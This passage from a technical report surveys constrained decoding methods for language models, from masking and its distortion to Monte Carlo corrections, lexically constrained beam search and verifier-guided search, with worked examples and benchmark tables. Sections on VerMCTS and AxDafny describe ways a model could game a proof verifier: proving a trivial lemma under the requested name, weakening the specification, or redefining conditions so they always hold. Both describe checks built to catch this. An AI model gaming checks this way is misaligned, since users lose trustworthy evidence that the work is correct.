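Computing $c$ exactly is infeasible for ordinary language models because it requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. The grammar doesn't simplify this sum, because the model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole text so far. Two prefixes can leave the parser in the same state and still have very different values of $c$.

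Park and colleagues observed the effect in Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a binary string that ends with a 1, about 90% of its answers did. When they also enforced the five-bit grammar, 30% did. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and the only string starting with 0 that the grammar allowed was 00000.

### Why masking never makes a valid output less likely

The same formula also yields the more favourable result of Nguyen and colleagues, who tested it on eleven open models as well: masking never makes a correct answer less likely if the constraint allows it. Each $Z_t$ is a probability, so it is at most 1, and so is the product. Dividing by it can't make a number smaller:

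$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \ \geq\ p(x) \quad \text{for every valid } x$$

If the mask blocks any token with a positive probability along the way to the correct answer, that answer becomes strictly more likely. If greedy decoding would produce a valid output without the mask, adding the mask doesn't change the output, because it blocks none of the tokens in it.

Nguyen and colleagues' main assumption, which they call "soundness", is that the constraint allows the correct answer. This report uses the term "completeness" for this property, meaning that the checker doesn't reject acceptable outputs. The proof also holds the prompt and any earlier reasoning fixed. It counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, so it doesn't cover comparisons in which a human reader gives credit for a badly formatted answer.

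This result is compatible with the distortion because it compares the masked model with the unmasked model, while the distortion is measured against the conditional distribution. Suppose the five-bit model's user wants a valid string that ends in 1, as eight of the 17 do. The model produces one 8/32 of the time, or 25%, with or without the mask. Under the conditional distribution, it would do so 8/17 of the time, or 47%. Masking doesn't raise the 25% because it moves all the invalid strings' probability, 15/32, to 00000, which doesn't end in 1.

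Mixtral's fall from 90% to 30% is also consistent with the proof, because the 90% includes strings of any length, and many of those break the five-bit rule.

However, the conditional distribution isn't always the better target. In the earlier example, a model lists colours and must avoid "purple". If at every step it gives 0.60 to "purple", 0.36 to the allowed colours together and 0.04 to the end-of-text token, a masked list ends with probability 0.04/0.40 = 0.10 at each step and gains nine more colours on average. Under the conditional distribution, the list ends immediately with probability 0.64 and gains only 0.56 colours on average, because a list that stops early has had few chances to include "purple". Someone who wanted a long list would prefer the mask. Matching the conditional distribution keeps the output faithful to the model but doesn't necessarily improve the answers, so the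 correction methods need evidence on both faithfulness and answer quality.

### Discarding outputs and learning from the failures

Rejection sampling needs no correction because it samples from the conditional distribution by construction, but it takes an average of $1/V$ attempts. For the five-bit strings, that is 32/17, or about 1.9. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for the database SQLite. Only 2 of 500 outputs followed the grammar, which puts the average at about 250 attempts.

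Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that the number of attempts can also grow exponentially with output length. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, an output of 200 tokens takes about 7 attempts on average, and one of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000.

Park and colleagues' method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), estimates $c$ from earlier samples. It begins as ordinary masking, with $c$ set to 1 for every viable prefix. After each output, the software adds up the probability that the mask removed and lowers its estimates of $c$ for that output's prefixes. When the five-bit model first writes 00000, the mask has blocked half of the probability four times in a row. The software therefore reduces $c$ after a first 0 to 1/16, and from then on the model starts with 0 with probability 1/17.

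The estimates start too high and fall towards the true values, so with enough samples the method reaches the conditional distribution. But a real grammar has an enormous number of prefixes, and each sample corrects the estimates only for the prefixes it contains. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the method needs thousands of samples.

They measured progress with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution $Q$ is from a target $P$:

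$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence of the masked distribution from the conditional one is zero when the two match, and about 0.47 for the five-bit strings. On the SQLite scripts, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the conditional distribution than samples from plain masking. This is probably because ASAp lowers the estimates on explored paths, which leads the model to unexplored paths where the estimates are still too high.

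### Monte Carlo corrections

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues wanted the SQLite scripts for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to find bugs. A sampler that keeps returning the same unlikely script is of little use for this, even if the script is valid. They instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with one valid output and, at each step, either keeps it or replaces it with another.

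The software generates the first output under a mask. It then cuts the output at a random point and has the model write a new ending, again under the mask. If $x$ is the old version, $y$ is the new one and $r(x \to y)$ is the chance of proposing $y$ from $x$, the software switches to $y$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y)\, r(y \to x)}{p(x)\, r(x \to y)}\right)$$

The unknown $V$ would appear in both halves of the fraction, so it cancels.

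The simplest variant always cuts at the beginning. The fraction then reduces to the product of allowed masses for $y$ divided by the product for $x$. This product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other valid five-bit string, so the software always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after one round, 0.16 after two and 0.10 after three. It approaches 1/17, or about 0.06.

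Every output is valid however early the process stops. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that more rounds always bring the distribution closer to the conditional distribution, as long as the software sometimes restarts from an empty output. Each round takes extra computation because the model generates part or all of another output. In their tests on SQLite and on libxml2, a library for reading XML files, fuzzers that started from these samples covered more of the tested code than fuzzers that started from masked or ASAp samples.

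Sequential Monte Carlo makes its corrections while the outputs are still being generated. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposes it for language models and describes the computation required as similar to that of beam search. The software generates several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. At each step, it adds a token to each particle under the mask and multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. When the weights become too uneven, it redraws the set at random in proportion to weight, which tends to copy high-weight particles and drop low-weight ones.

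In the five-bit example, about half the particles begin with 0. If particles aren't redrawn, the weights of that half are halved at each of the next four steps and end at 1/16, while the other weights stay at 1. The weighted share of 00000 is then about 1/17, and it approaches 1/17 as the number of particles grows.

A weight can also include the results of checks that are too slow to run on every token. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) used such checks to test whether each column in a database query belongs to the query's tables, and to test by simulation whether a known plan reaches the goal the model has written. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with ten particles for the weighted methods. The scores are accuracy for goals and queries, and drug-likeness from 0 to 1 for molecules.

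| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| Grammar mask, weights applied at the end | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Weights, slow checks and redrawing | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 |

The third row isolates the correction for distortion, which added about four points for molecules and queries and nothing for planning goals. The much larger gains in the last row depend on the slow checks and the redrawing. Loula and colleagues call the effect of the weights modest, and suggest that masking distorts the model's probabilities less in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

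### Estimating the allowed mass

Sequential Monte Carlo needs the total probability of the allowed tokens at every step. Computing it exactly means checking the whole vocabulary, which is impractical when the checker is slow. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) estimate it from a handful of checks.

The software chooses each token by the draw-and-check method, removing tokens that fail until one passes. It then keeps drawing until a token passes for the second time, only to gather information. Its estimate of the allowed mass is

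$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1}$$

where $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and $n$ is the number that failed in both rounds.

At the second step of a five-bit string that started with 0, only another 0 is legal, so the true allowed mass is 1/2. A quarter of the time, the software draws 0 twice and the estimate is 1. Another quarter of the time, it draws 0, then 1, then 0, and the estimate is 1/2. In the remaining half, it draws 1 first, which gives $\psi = 1/2$, $n = 1$ and an estimate of 1/4. The average is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Individual estimates are noisy, but they are right on average, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo.

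Most steps required checking only two or three tokens. On a task of matching complicated text patterns, drawing tokens took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary, with no loss of accuracy. The sLua code generator of Li and colleagues draws and removes tokens in the same way, but without the weights. They found this more than three times as fast as preparing a table of allowed tokens, because the rules change after every few tokens.

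Lipkin and colleagues compared the weighted method, using five particles, with a plain constraint and with a form of rejection sampling that makes ten attempts and keeps the valid ones. Each cell shows the score and the seconds per task.

| Task | Plain constraint | Ten attempts | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 (1.07 s) | 0.600 (2.76 s) | 0.608 (5.33 s) |
| JSON | 0.781 (3.78 s) | 0.845 (6.24 s) | 0.903 (10.51 s) |
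| Planning goals | 0.180 (0.77 s) | 0.205 (4.55 s) | 0.528 (2.62 s) |
| Molecules | 0.568 (0.58 s) | 0.539 (1.96 s) | 0.568 (1.52 s) |
| Text patterns | 0.993 (0.13 s) | 0.781 (0.28 s) | 0.990 (0.36 s) |

The weights improved results on the first three tasks but not on the last two, molecules and text patterns. The checkers for those two accept a prefix only if it has a valid completion. The other three checkers sometimes accept a prefix that has none, and then the particle's weight collapses and another particle replaces it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from abandoning these prefixes rather than from restoring the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. For database queries, the ten plain attempts did about as well in half the time.

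### Going back by the right amount

The methods described so far either generate several outputs or regenerate one many times. AdapTrack works on a single output and returns to an earlier token when the mask has blocked too much. After each step, it lowers its estimates of $c$ for the prefixes it has passed through, as ASAp does, and recalculates the probability of every token already in the text. It keeps each token with a chance equal to the token's new probability divided by its old probability.

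In the PyTorch example, ruling out `matrix_rank` as invalid lowers the probability of the token `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. The software has about a 0.9% chance of keeping `matrix`. Otherwise, it goes back and chooses another token, most probably the one that begins `linalg`.

The rule also gives the right answer for five-bit strings. A first 0 survives the four later steps with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17, whose product is 2/17. The model writes a first 0 half the time, so 00000 has probability 1/17.

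Yongmin Li and colleagues prove that the method follows the conditional distribution as far as the software can estimate it from the prefixes it has explored. Compared with masking, it improved the choice of function names by up to 361% in relative terms on a synthetic dataset built from functions that had moved to longer names in a newer version of TensorFlow. The gain was at most 39% on real code that uses the same functions, and at most 8% on HumanEval and 6% on MBPP, where a type checker supplied the constraint. The distortion can be severe, but it seems to matter much less in everyday code than in code chosen to provoke it.

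AdapTrack checks every possible next token at each step. Melcer and colleagues' method, Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD), avoids these checks by intervening only when the model samples a forbidden token. It then applies the same keep-or-replace rule from the start of the text and resumes generation at the first token that fails, which is usually a recent one the model was uncertain about. Masking replaces only the forbidden token, while the version of ASAp that Melcer and colleagues tested returns to the beginning of the text.

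AprAD still distorts the model's probabilities somewhat. Suppose a model writes AA, AB, BA and BB with equal probability, and AA is forbidden. The conditional distribution gives AB a probability of 1/3, and masking gives it 1/2. AprAD intervenes only when the model writes AA, which happens a quarter of the time, and it keeps the first A in two thirds of those cases. The output is then AB, so AB has a total probability of 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3, or about 0.42.

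Melcer and colleagues tested the methods on lipograms, which are texts that avoid a particular letter. They gave Mistral-7B 25 prompts that each forbade one vowel, and stopped each run after 2,000 calls to the model. Four AI researchers, who did not know which method had produced which text, rated the writing from 1 to 5 and how well it respected the spirit of the rule from 1 to 3.

| Method | Writing quality | Spirit of the rule | Model calls per token of output |
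|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Instruction and mask | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Instruction and ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| Instruction and AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

The instruction alone failed every time. With a mask, the model often started a word it could not finish and then misspelled it, for example writing "unches" for "inches". ASAp usually ran out of calls after a few words. AprAD could go back and choose a different word, so its texts read almost as well as the unconstrained ones.

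The differences were smaller on code. Melcer and colleagues had StarCoder2 15B write Python for BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, and used a checker that detects invented names. Across the whole benchmark, 30.6% of programs passed their tests without a constraint, 30.8% with a mask, and 31.6% with either ASAp or AprAD. Most programs had no invented names to correct. On the fifth of tasks where the methods produced different programs, 21.4% passed without a constraint, 22.1% with a mask, 26.1% with ASAp, and 25.9% with AprAD.

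### Learning the correction in advance

All these methods do the extra computation for the correction during generation. Özgü and colleagues do most of it beforehand, by building a small model that predicts $c$. Their tool, SHIM, bases the prediction on the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token, all of which the masking software already has. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction and rescales. It can't make an invalid output possible, because the mask still applies.

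The predictor learns from 1,000 outputs that the language model generates without a constraint, each labeled by whether it follows the grammar. Fitting it takes at most five minutes. The approach presumably needs a reasonable number of valid examples. Llama succeeded on the SQLite grammar twice in 500 attempts, so 1,000 outputs would contain about four valid examples.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for formulas about binary numbers. On average, the KL divergence from the conditional distribution was 0.16 with masking, 0.35 with ASAp after 100 samples, and 0.04 with the simpler of SHIM's two full versions, a logistic regression. An output took 2.97 seconds with masking, 16.62 with ASAp and 2.52 with SHIM. SHIM may save time by steering the model away from prefixes that force a long ending.

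The same version was closer to the conditional distribution than masking was on three of four database queries. It was further away on the fourth, the only one that combined tables. The parser's state doesn't record which column belongs to which table. ASAp was too slow to be practical here, taking about 84 minutes to produce one sample under the full grammar. Özgü and colleagues measured only speed and closeness to the conditional distribution, so it is unclear whether SHIM's outputs are also more often correct.

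### A case where exact conditioning is feasible

The five-bit example is easy to solve because each bit is independent of the others. The software can work backwards from the end and compute $c$ for each state of a finite automaton instead of each prefix:

$$c_t(s) = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\, c_{t+1}(\delta(s, v))$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and $\delta(s, v)$ is the state reached from $s$ after that token. After the last position, $c$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the text, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially.

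Diffusion language models fit this pattern, within limits, though ordinary language models don't. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, many at a time. In each round, the model predicts every position separately, so a position-by-position mask would not even guarantee valid output. For example, if "1." and ".1" are both legal numbers, a decimal point is legal in either position, and the model could write "..".

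*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) uses a backward calculation of this kind to sample all the positions together from the exact conditional distribution for that round. It also rearranges the calculation so that the number of sequential steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. On a set of real function calls, the constraint raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with sampling, and decoding took less than 5% longer. The baseline had no constraint, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from exact conditioning.

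The method is exact only within a round. After each round, the model keeps some of the tokens, blanks out the rest and predicts again, and the calculation can't account for those later predictions. Sampling exactly from the conditional distribution over finished texts is therefore still intractable, as it is for models that write from left to right.

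## Search when a violation shows up late

A mask works when the checker can identify a token that would break a requirement before the model writes it. Some violations can't be detected that early. If a text must mention a price, the checker can only block the end-of-text token until a price appears, and the model may reach the length limit without mentioning one. Similarly, every line of a proof can be a valid step, yet the proof can end without establishing the result. In such cases the software has to keep several unfinished texts, go back to an earlier point, or start again, all of which require extra generation.

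### Sentences that must contain given words

Required words first attracted attention as a problem in machine translation. A client may insist on its own technical terms, or a translator may correct one phrase and want the rest of the sentence to fit around it. The sentence still has to make sense, so software can't insert a missing word just anywhere.

The early methods all extend beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once. At each step the model proposes continuations of every candidate, and the software keeps the $k$ most probable results, called the beam, where $k$ is often 10. Ordinary beam search tends to lose required words, because a candidate that has just used an unusual word is less probable than the others and the software drops it.

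Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, protect such candidates by keeping a separate beam for each number of required tokens already in the text. A candidate stays at the same count when it continues freely, and moves up a beam when it starts a required phrase or adds the next token of one it has begun. Candidates compete only with others in their own beam, and only those in the top beam, which contain every required token, can end.

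In the same year, Peter Anderson and others published a method that keeps a separate beam for every combination of required words, so a text containing "dog" doesn't compete with one containing "ball". The number of combinations doubles with each added word. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) instead divides a single beam of fixed size among the counts of required words included so far, and passes unused places to neighbouring counts. The table shows how many candidates each method keeps at one step if $k$ is 10 and every required word is a single token.

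| Required words | A beam for each combination | A beam for each count | One shared beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 320 | 60 | 10 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 110 | 10 |

Post and Vilar's method took about 0.6 seconds per sentence however many words it had to include, roughly three times as long as translation without required words. But a small beam hurt quality. With a beam size of 5, requiring four words taken at random from a human translation produced a lower score than requiring none, even though the words were correct.

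With a large enough beam, the model placed required words well. Post and Vilar compared each word's position in the human translation with its position in the model's and found a correlation of 0.82. When they required a word that didn't suit the sentence, such as "weak" in one example, the model put it somewhere arbitrary.

### Easy words first, and looking ahead

*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) examines a flaw in grid beam search. Partial texts that contain the same number of required words compete even if the words are different, so those with common words tend to win. This leaves the rare words until the end of the sentence, where they may fit badly.

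Suppose a sentence must contain "water" and "trombone" (the numbers here are invented). One candidate has used "water" and has a probability of $10^{-4}$. Another has used "trombone" and has a probability of $10^{-5}$. Grid beam search prefers the first. But if "trombone" typically has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and "water" $10^{-3}$, the second candidate has the better prospects, at $10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8}$ against $10^{-4} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-10}$. Papay and Klinger's correction ranks each candidate $h$ by

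$$\ln P(h) - C(h)$$

where $C(h)$ adds up the negative logarithms of the typical probabilities of the tokens still to come.

Each of 1,000 one-sentence stories by TinyLlama-1.1B had to include five random words. Ordinary grid beam search tended slightly but clearly to put common words first, and the correction removed this tendency. The corrected sentences were also slightly more probable under the model. Using a separate beam for each combination produced the most probable sentences, but took 47 seconds per sentence, compared with about 21 for either version of the grid.

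The prompt in these tests did not mention the required words. When Papay and Klinger included them, the typical probabilities changed and the corrected search became erratic, so an instruction and this kind of search may not combine well.

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) lets the user state requirements as a list of logical clauses. Each clause offers alternatives, such as "run", "ran" or "running", and the user can also forbid words. The search looks for a probable text that satisfies every clause. It gives partial credit for an unfinished phrase, so "The boy climbs an apple" gets half the credit for "apple tree".

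That credit still depends only on what the model has already written. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) also considers what might come next. The model drafts a short continuation for each candidate, and the candidate gets a bonus based on how probable a required word that is still missing becomes at any point in the draft. If the sentence needs "snow", this can favour "winter" over "summer" even where "summer" is the more probable next word. Drafts of 5 to 7 tokens worked best, and longer ones did worse, probably because distant guesses are unreliable.

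The bonus roughly estimates how likely a prefix is to lead to a valid ending, which masking doesn't take into account. A more recent approach gets this estimate from a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applies this approach to robot planning.

Lu and colleagues tested the methods on turning tables of data into sentences, using a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 0.1% of the available examples. BLEU measures overlap with human-written text.

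| Method | Required information included | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 73.6% | 42.8 |
| Grid beam search | 94.1% | 40.7 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.6% | 47.6 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | 100% | 49.2 |

Grid beam search included more of the information than ordinary beam search but wrote worse sentences. Lookahead improved both. In a test that required the words "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", grid beam search produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", and lookahead produced "A dog running with a ball in its mouth".

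GPT-2 couldn't reliably follow an instruction to include four given words, but current models can. So these methods now matter mainly for translation models that don't take instructions and for terms that must always appear.

### Checking a proof before it is finished

Checking that a text contains the required words is easy, even though placing them is hard. With a proof, the check itself can come late, and the delay makes the model write many more lines. Suppose a model is writing a ten-line program and has an even chance of getting each line right. If the checker can evaluate only the whole program, the model needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 lines. If it can evaluate each half separately, the average falls to 320 lines, and if it can evaluate every line, to 20.

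*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves a general version of this. Even in very simple settings, a checker that decides whether a prefix has a valid completion can make an intractable task tractable.

Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024), in *VerMCTS*, applied the idea to Dafny and Coq. In these languages a programmer can state what a program should do and prove that it does so, and software called a verifier checks the proof. Their method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which became well known through programs that play Go. The positions in the tree are unfinished programs, and a move adds one line in Dafny or one command in Coq. Each round has four steps:

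1. Starting from the prompt, the software follows the highest-scoring branch to an unfinished program at the edge of the tree.
2. The model writes the next line, and the verifier returns +1 if the program passes so far, −1 if it contains an error, or 0 if it is too early to judge. After a 0, the model adds another line and the verifier tries again. Too many zeros in a row count as −1.
3. After a +1, the extended program joins the tree. After a −1, the software discards the new lines, because no continuation could repair them.
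4. The software adds the result to the record of every program on the path back to the start.

The search ends when a complete program passes or the budget runs out. In step 1, the score of a program $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = p_s\, c\, \sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_s}} + \bar{v}_s$$

where $N_s$ is the number of visits to $s$, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the program it extends, and $\bar{v}_s$ is the average result so far. The square root favours branches that the search has rarely visited. Brandfonbrener and colleagues set $c$ to 3, and $p_s$ to 1 for an ordinary program.

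The model could write too many different lines at any point for the software to list them all in advance. A fixed number of alternatives would waste effort on easy lines and might include no good option for hard ones. Every program therefore gets an extra branch called "widen", with an initial value of 0 and $p_s = 0.1$. When the search selects this branch, the model writes another alternative at that point.

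For example, suppose the search has visited a program 20 times and has tried only one next line, which it followed on 18 of those visits with an average result of −0.9. That line scores $3\sqrt{\ln 20 / 18} - 0.9$, or about 0.32. A widen branch with one visit and a value of 0 scores higher, at $0.3\sqrt{\ln 20}$, or about 0.52, so the model tries a different line. If the first line had an average result of 0, it would score 1.22 and the search would go deeper instead.

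A +1 is an optimistic score, since a program that passes so far may still be impossible to finish. Errors can also appear late. In one Dafny example, the model put a clause in a function's header where it didn't belong, but the verifier could confirm the error only after the model had written the whole function. Dafny therefore gives feedback one function at a time. Coq gives feedback after every command, but this helps only to a limited extent with long proofs, which need planning.

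### The results of VerMCTS and its hidden check

The test set had 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six of the same ones in Coq. One is to write a function that inserts a number into a search tree, and to prove that the tree then contains the number and is still in order. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran each method with Phind-CodeLlama-34B and measured how often it succeeded within a given number of generated tokens.

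At 5,000 tokens, VerMCTS succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than repeated sampling of whole programs. In Dafny, its success rate was about four times that of repeated sampling. In Coq, repeated sampling solved nothing within the token budget. A tree search that ran the verifier only on complete programs came second on average. One Dafny problem and three Coq problems remained unsolved by every method. The token count excludes the verifier's running time, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues treat as small compared with the time needed to run the model.

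The weakest method was Reflexion, in which the model reads the verifier's error messages in its prompt and tries again. The model may have been poor at interpreting errors in languages it had rarely seen in training, or at handling prompts that grew long as messages accumulated. It may also have stuck with a faulty approach where a tree search would have backtracked.

The model wrote its own lemmas (the statements to be proved), so it could have given the requested name to a trivial statement and proved that instead. To catch this, the software added a second lemma that stated the intended property and relied on the model's lemma for its proof. For the factorial problem, the second lemma states that `fac(n) > 0` and cites the model's `FacPositive`, so it fails if the model proved something weaker. The model never saw this check and couldn't use it as a hint.

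The published check for one property of list reversal is an empty placeholder. The check also tests only the lemma, not the function, so a "factorial" that always returned 1 would pass.

### Searching inside a mask

VerMCTS lets the model write an illegal line and then discards it. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) instead blocks illegal tokens with a mask and searches only among legal outputs. Its main test is Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges blocks into a target arrangement. The rules depend on the situation. For example, the hand can't pick up a block while holding another. SEM-CTRL expresses these rules in a grammar with logical conditions attached, and a solver applies them to every token.

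A legal plan can still achieve nothing, for example by picking up a block and putting it down again. Albinhassan and colleagues keep the goal out of the mask because including it would require a new constraint for every puzzle. They use a tree search to pursue the goal instead, and each move in the search is a single token. The mask leaves only 1 to 15 options at each point, so the search can go deep without discarding any legal plan. From each new position, the model completes a plan under the mask, and the software scores the plan by how far its final state is from the goal.

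They tested the mask and the search separately on 50 of the puzzles. "Best of many" means generating about as many plans as the tree search used and keeping the one with the best score.

| Method | Llama 1B, no mask | Llama 1B, mask | Llama 70B, no mask | Llama 70B, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0% | 6% | 30% | 40% |
| Best of many | 6% | 56% | 66% | 90% |
| Tree search | 12% | 76% | 46% | 98% |

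Masking a single attempt helped only a little, because a mask guarantees a legal plan but not a successful one. The mask and search work much better together. Most of the benefit came from generating many legal plans and picking the best, and tree search added another 8 to 20 points. A mask that enforced only syntax made no difference, either to a single attempt or to the best of many.

On all 600 puzzles, SEM-CTRL solved 74.0% with the 1B model and 96.8% with the 70B one. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini solved 96.5% and 98.5% without a constraint. The comparison favors SEM-CTRL, because it could test each plan against the goal and used a distance estimate from conventional planning software, and the reasoning models had neither. Stronger reasoning models are also now available.

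SEM-CTRL with the 70B model generated an average of 589 tokens per puzzle, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini. However, checking the rules took 36 seconds per puzzle, and 123 seconds on a set of artificial string patterns with deeply nested structure. Fine-tuning can reduce searching. After training on the full set of example plans, the 1B model needed about 13 complete plans per puzzle instead of 71.

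### Generate, validate and retry

The simplest alternative is to let the model write freely, check the finished output with ordinary software, and ask again if it fails. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compared this with masking on the 9,558 schemas that Geng and colleagues had collected. The model had up to five retries, either from scratch or with the validator's error message in the prompt. The figures show the share of schemas that got valid output.

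| Model | Method | First attempt | After retries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Provider's schema enforcement | 50.2% | – | 1.7 s |
| | Retry from scratch | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| | Retry with error message | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Provider's schema enforcement | 77.9% | – | 1.9 s |
| | Retry from scratch | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| | Retry with error message | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

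Lee and colleagues report 95% coverage, typically with 1 to 3 extra seconds per schema, compared with as little as 50% for popular constraint engines.

Most of the gap existed before any retry. GPT-5 nano's first unconstrained attempt was valid for 86% of schemas, far more than the provider's enforcement achieved. A schema that the service can't handle counts as a failure, and OpenAI's service had rejected most of the hard schemas in the earlier tests by Geng and colleagues. The comparison therefore reflects how much of JSON Schema the engines support more than it reflects the effect of masking.

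Some of that support is hard to provide. Lee and colleagues point out that a context-free grammar can't express every dependency between fields. A case study on the JSON Schema website gives the example of a list whose items must all differ, which forces the checker to remember every earlier item. A finite automaton could in principle handle other features on Lee and colleagues' list, such as a minimum text length, so some of the missing support is also due to unfinished engineering.

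Retrying also has limits, since about 6% of schemas still had no valid output after six attempts. If every attempt had an independent 86% chance of success, fewer than one schema in 100,000 would have failed all six, so the failures must be concentrated in schemas that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

Error messages helped most on the largest GitHub schemas, where GPT-5 nano with reasoning switched on reached 86.6% by retrying from scratch and 92.1% by retrying with the messages, compared with 9.5% under enforcement. On function calls, all three methods scored between 97% and 99%, so retrying gained almost nothing.

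JSON is very common in training data, which favours free generation. Lee and colleagues expect masking to remain useful for unfamiliar languages and for services that can't wait for a second attempt.

### An agent loop around a verifier

Error messages were the weakest method in the VerMCTS tests of 2024, but that may have been due more to the model than to the method. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) builds a retry loop for Dafny around much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model proposes a complete file, receives criticism and proposes another, up to 20 times, without a tree search.

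Each file has to pass four checks. The first confirms that the original specification is still there, so the model can't make the task easier by weakening it. The second searches for commands that tell Dafny to accept a statement without proof. The third runs the verifier, which tries to prove the program correct and reports which steps fail and where, sometimes with a counterexample. In the fourth, a language model checks for subtler cheating, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. The next prompt includes the last attempt, the criticism, and running notes on earlier attempts.

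On 250 competition programming problems translated into Dafny, the loop produced verified programs for 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The share was 75% for easy problems and 28% for hard ones.

DafnyBench, an easier benchmark, supplies the program, and the model only has to add the missing hints that the verifier needs to complete the proof. The loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 92.7% of 782 files, compared with 68.5% for a single attempt. Most of the improvement came within the first five rounds, whereas later rounds continued to help on the competition problems.

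Breen and colleagues did not compare the loop with 20 independent attempts, so it isn't clear how much the criticism contributed beyond the extra tries. Many of the verified programs were also too slow to be useful. Of the verified solutions to 75 easy problems, only 32 passed the original competition tests. The rest ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications had no speed requirements, so the verifier could not reject a program for being slow.

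### What the search costs

The figures below come from very different tasks and models, so they indicate the kind of overhead each method adds but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Text generated | Checker calls | Delay | Risk of never finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask alone | One output | Every token | Slight | Output can reach the length limit |
| Grid beam search, five words | Six beams of candidates | Every token, but trivial | 21 s per sentence | Low, though the sentence may be clumsy |
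| VerMCTS | Up to 5,000 tokens | After each line | Not reported | At least 4 of 15 problems unsolved |
| SEM-CTRL, Llama 70B | 589 tokens per puzzle | Every token | 36 s of checking per puzzle | Plans always legal, but 3% miss the goal |
| Validate and retry | Up to 6 outputs | One per output | 1–3 s extra | About 5% of schemas |
| AxDafny | Up to 20 files | One round per file | Not reported | 44% of competition problems |

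A mask takes the least computation when it works, but Loula and colleagues point out that it needs a check fast enough to run at every token. Their sequential Monte Carlo method can also use slower checks.

Going back during generation can be slow too, as it was for the "slop" sampler with its long ban lists. *ITERGEN* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2025) notes that current generation libraries work from left to right and have no systematic support for going back.

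The choice depends first on how often the model succeeds unaided. If it usually does, as with JSON, validating the output and retrying is simple and checks the whole rule, including parts that no engine can enforce. This probably also works for required words when the model follows instructions well. Beam search is still the natural method for a translation model that can't take instructions.

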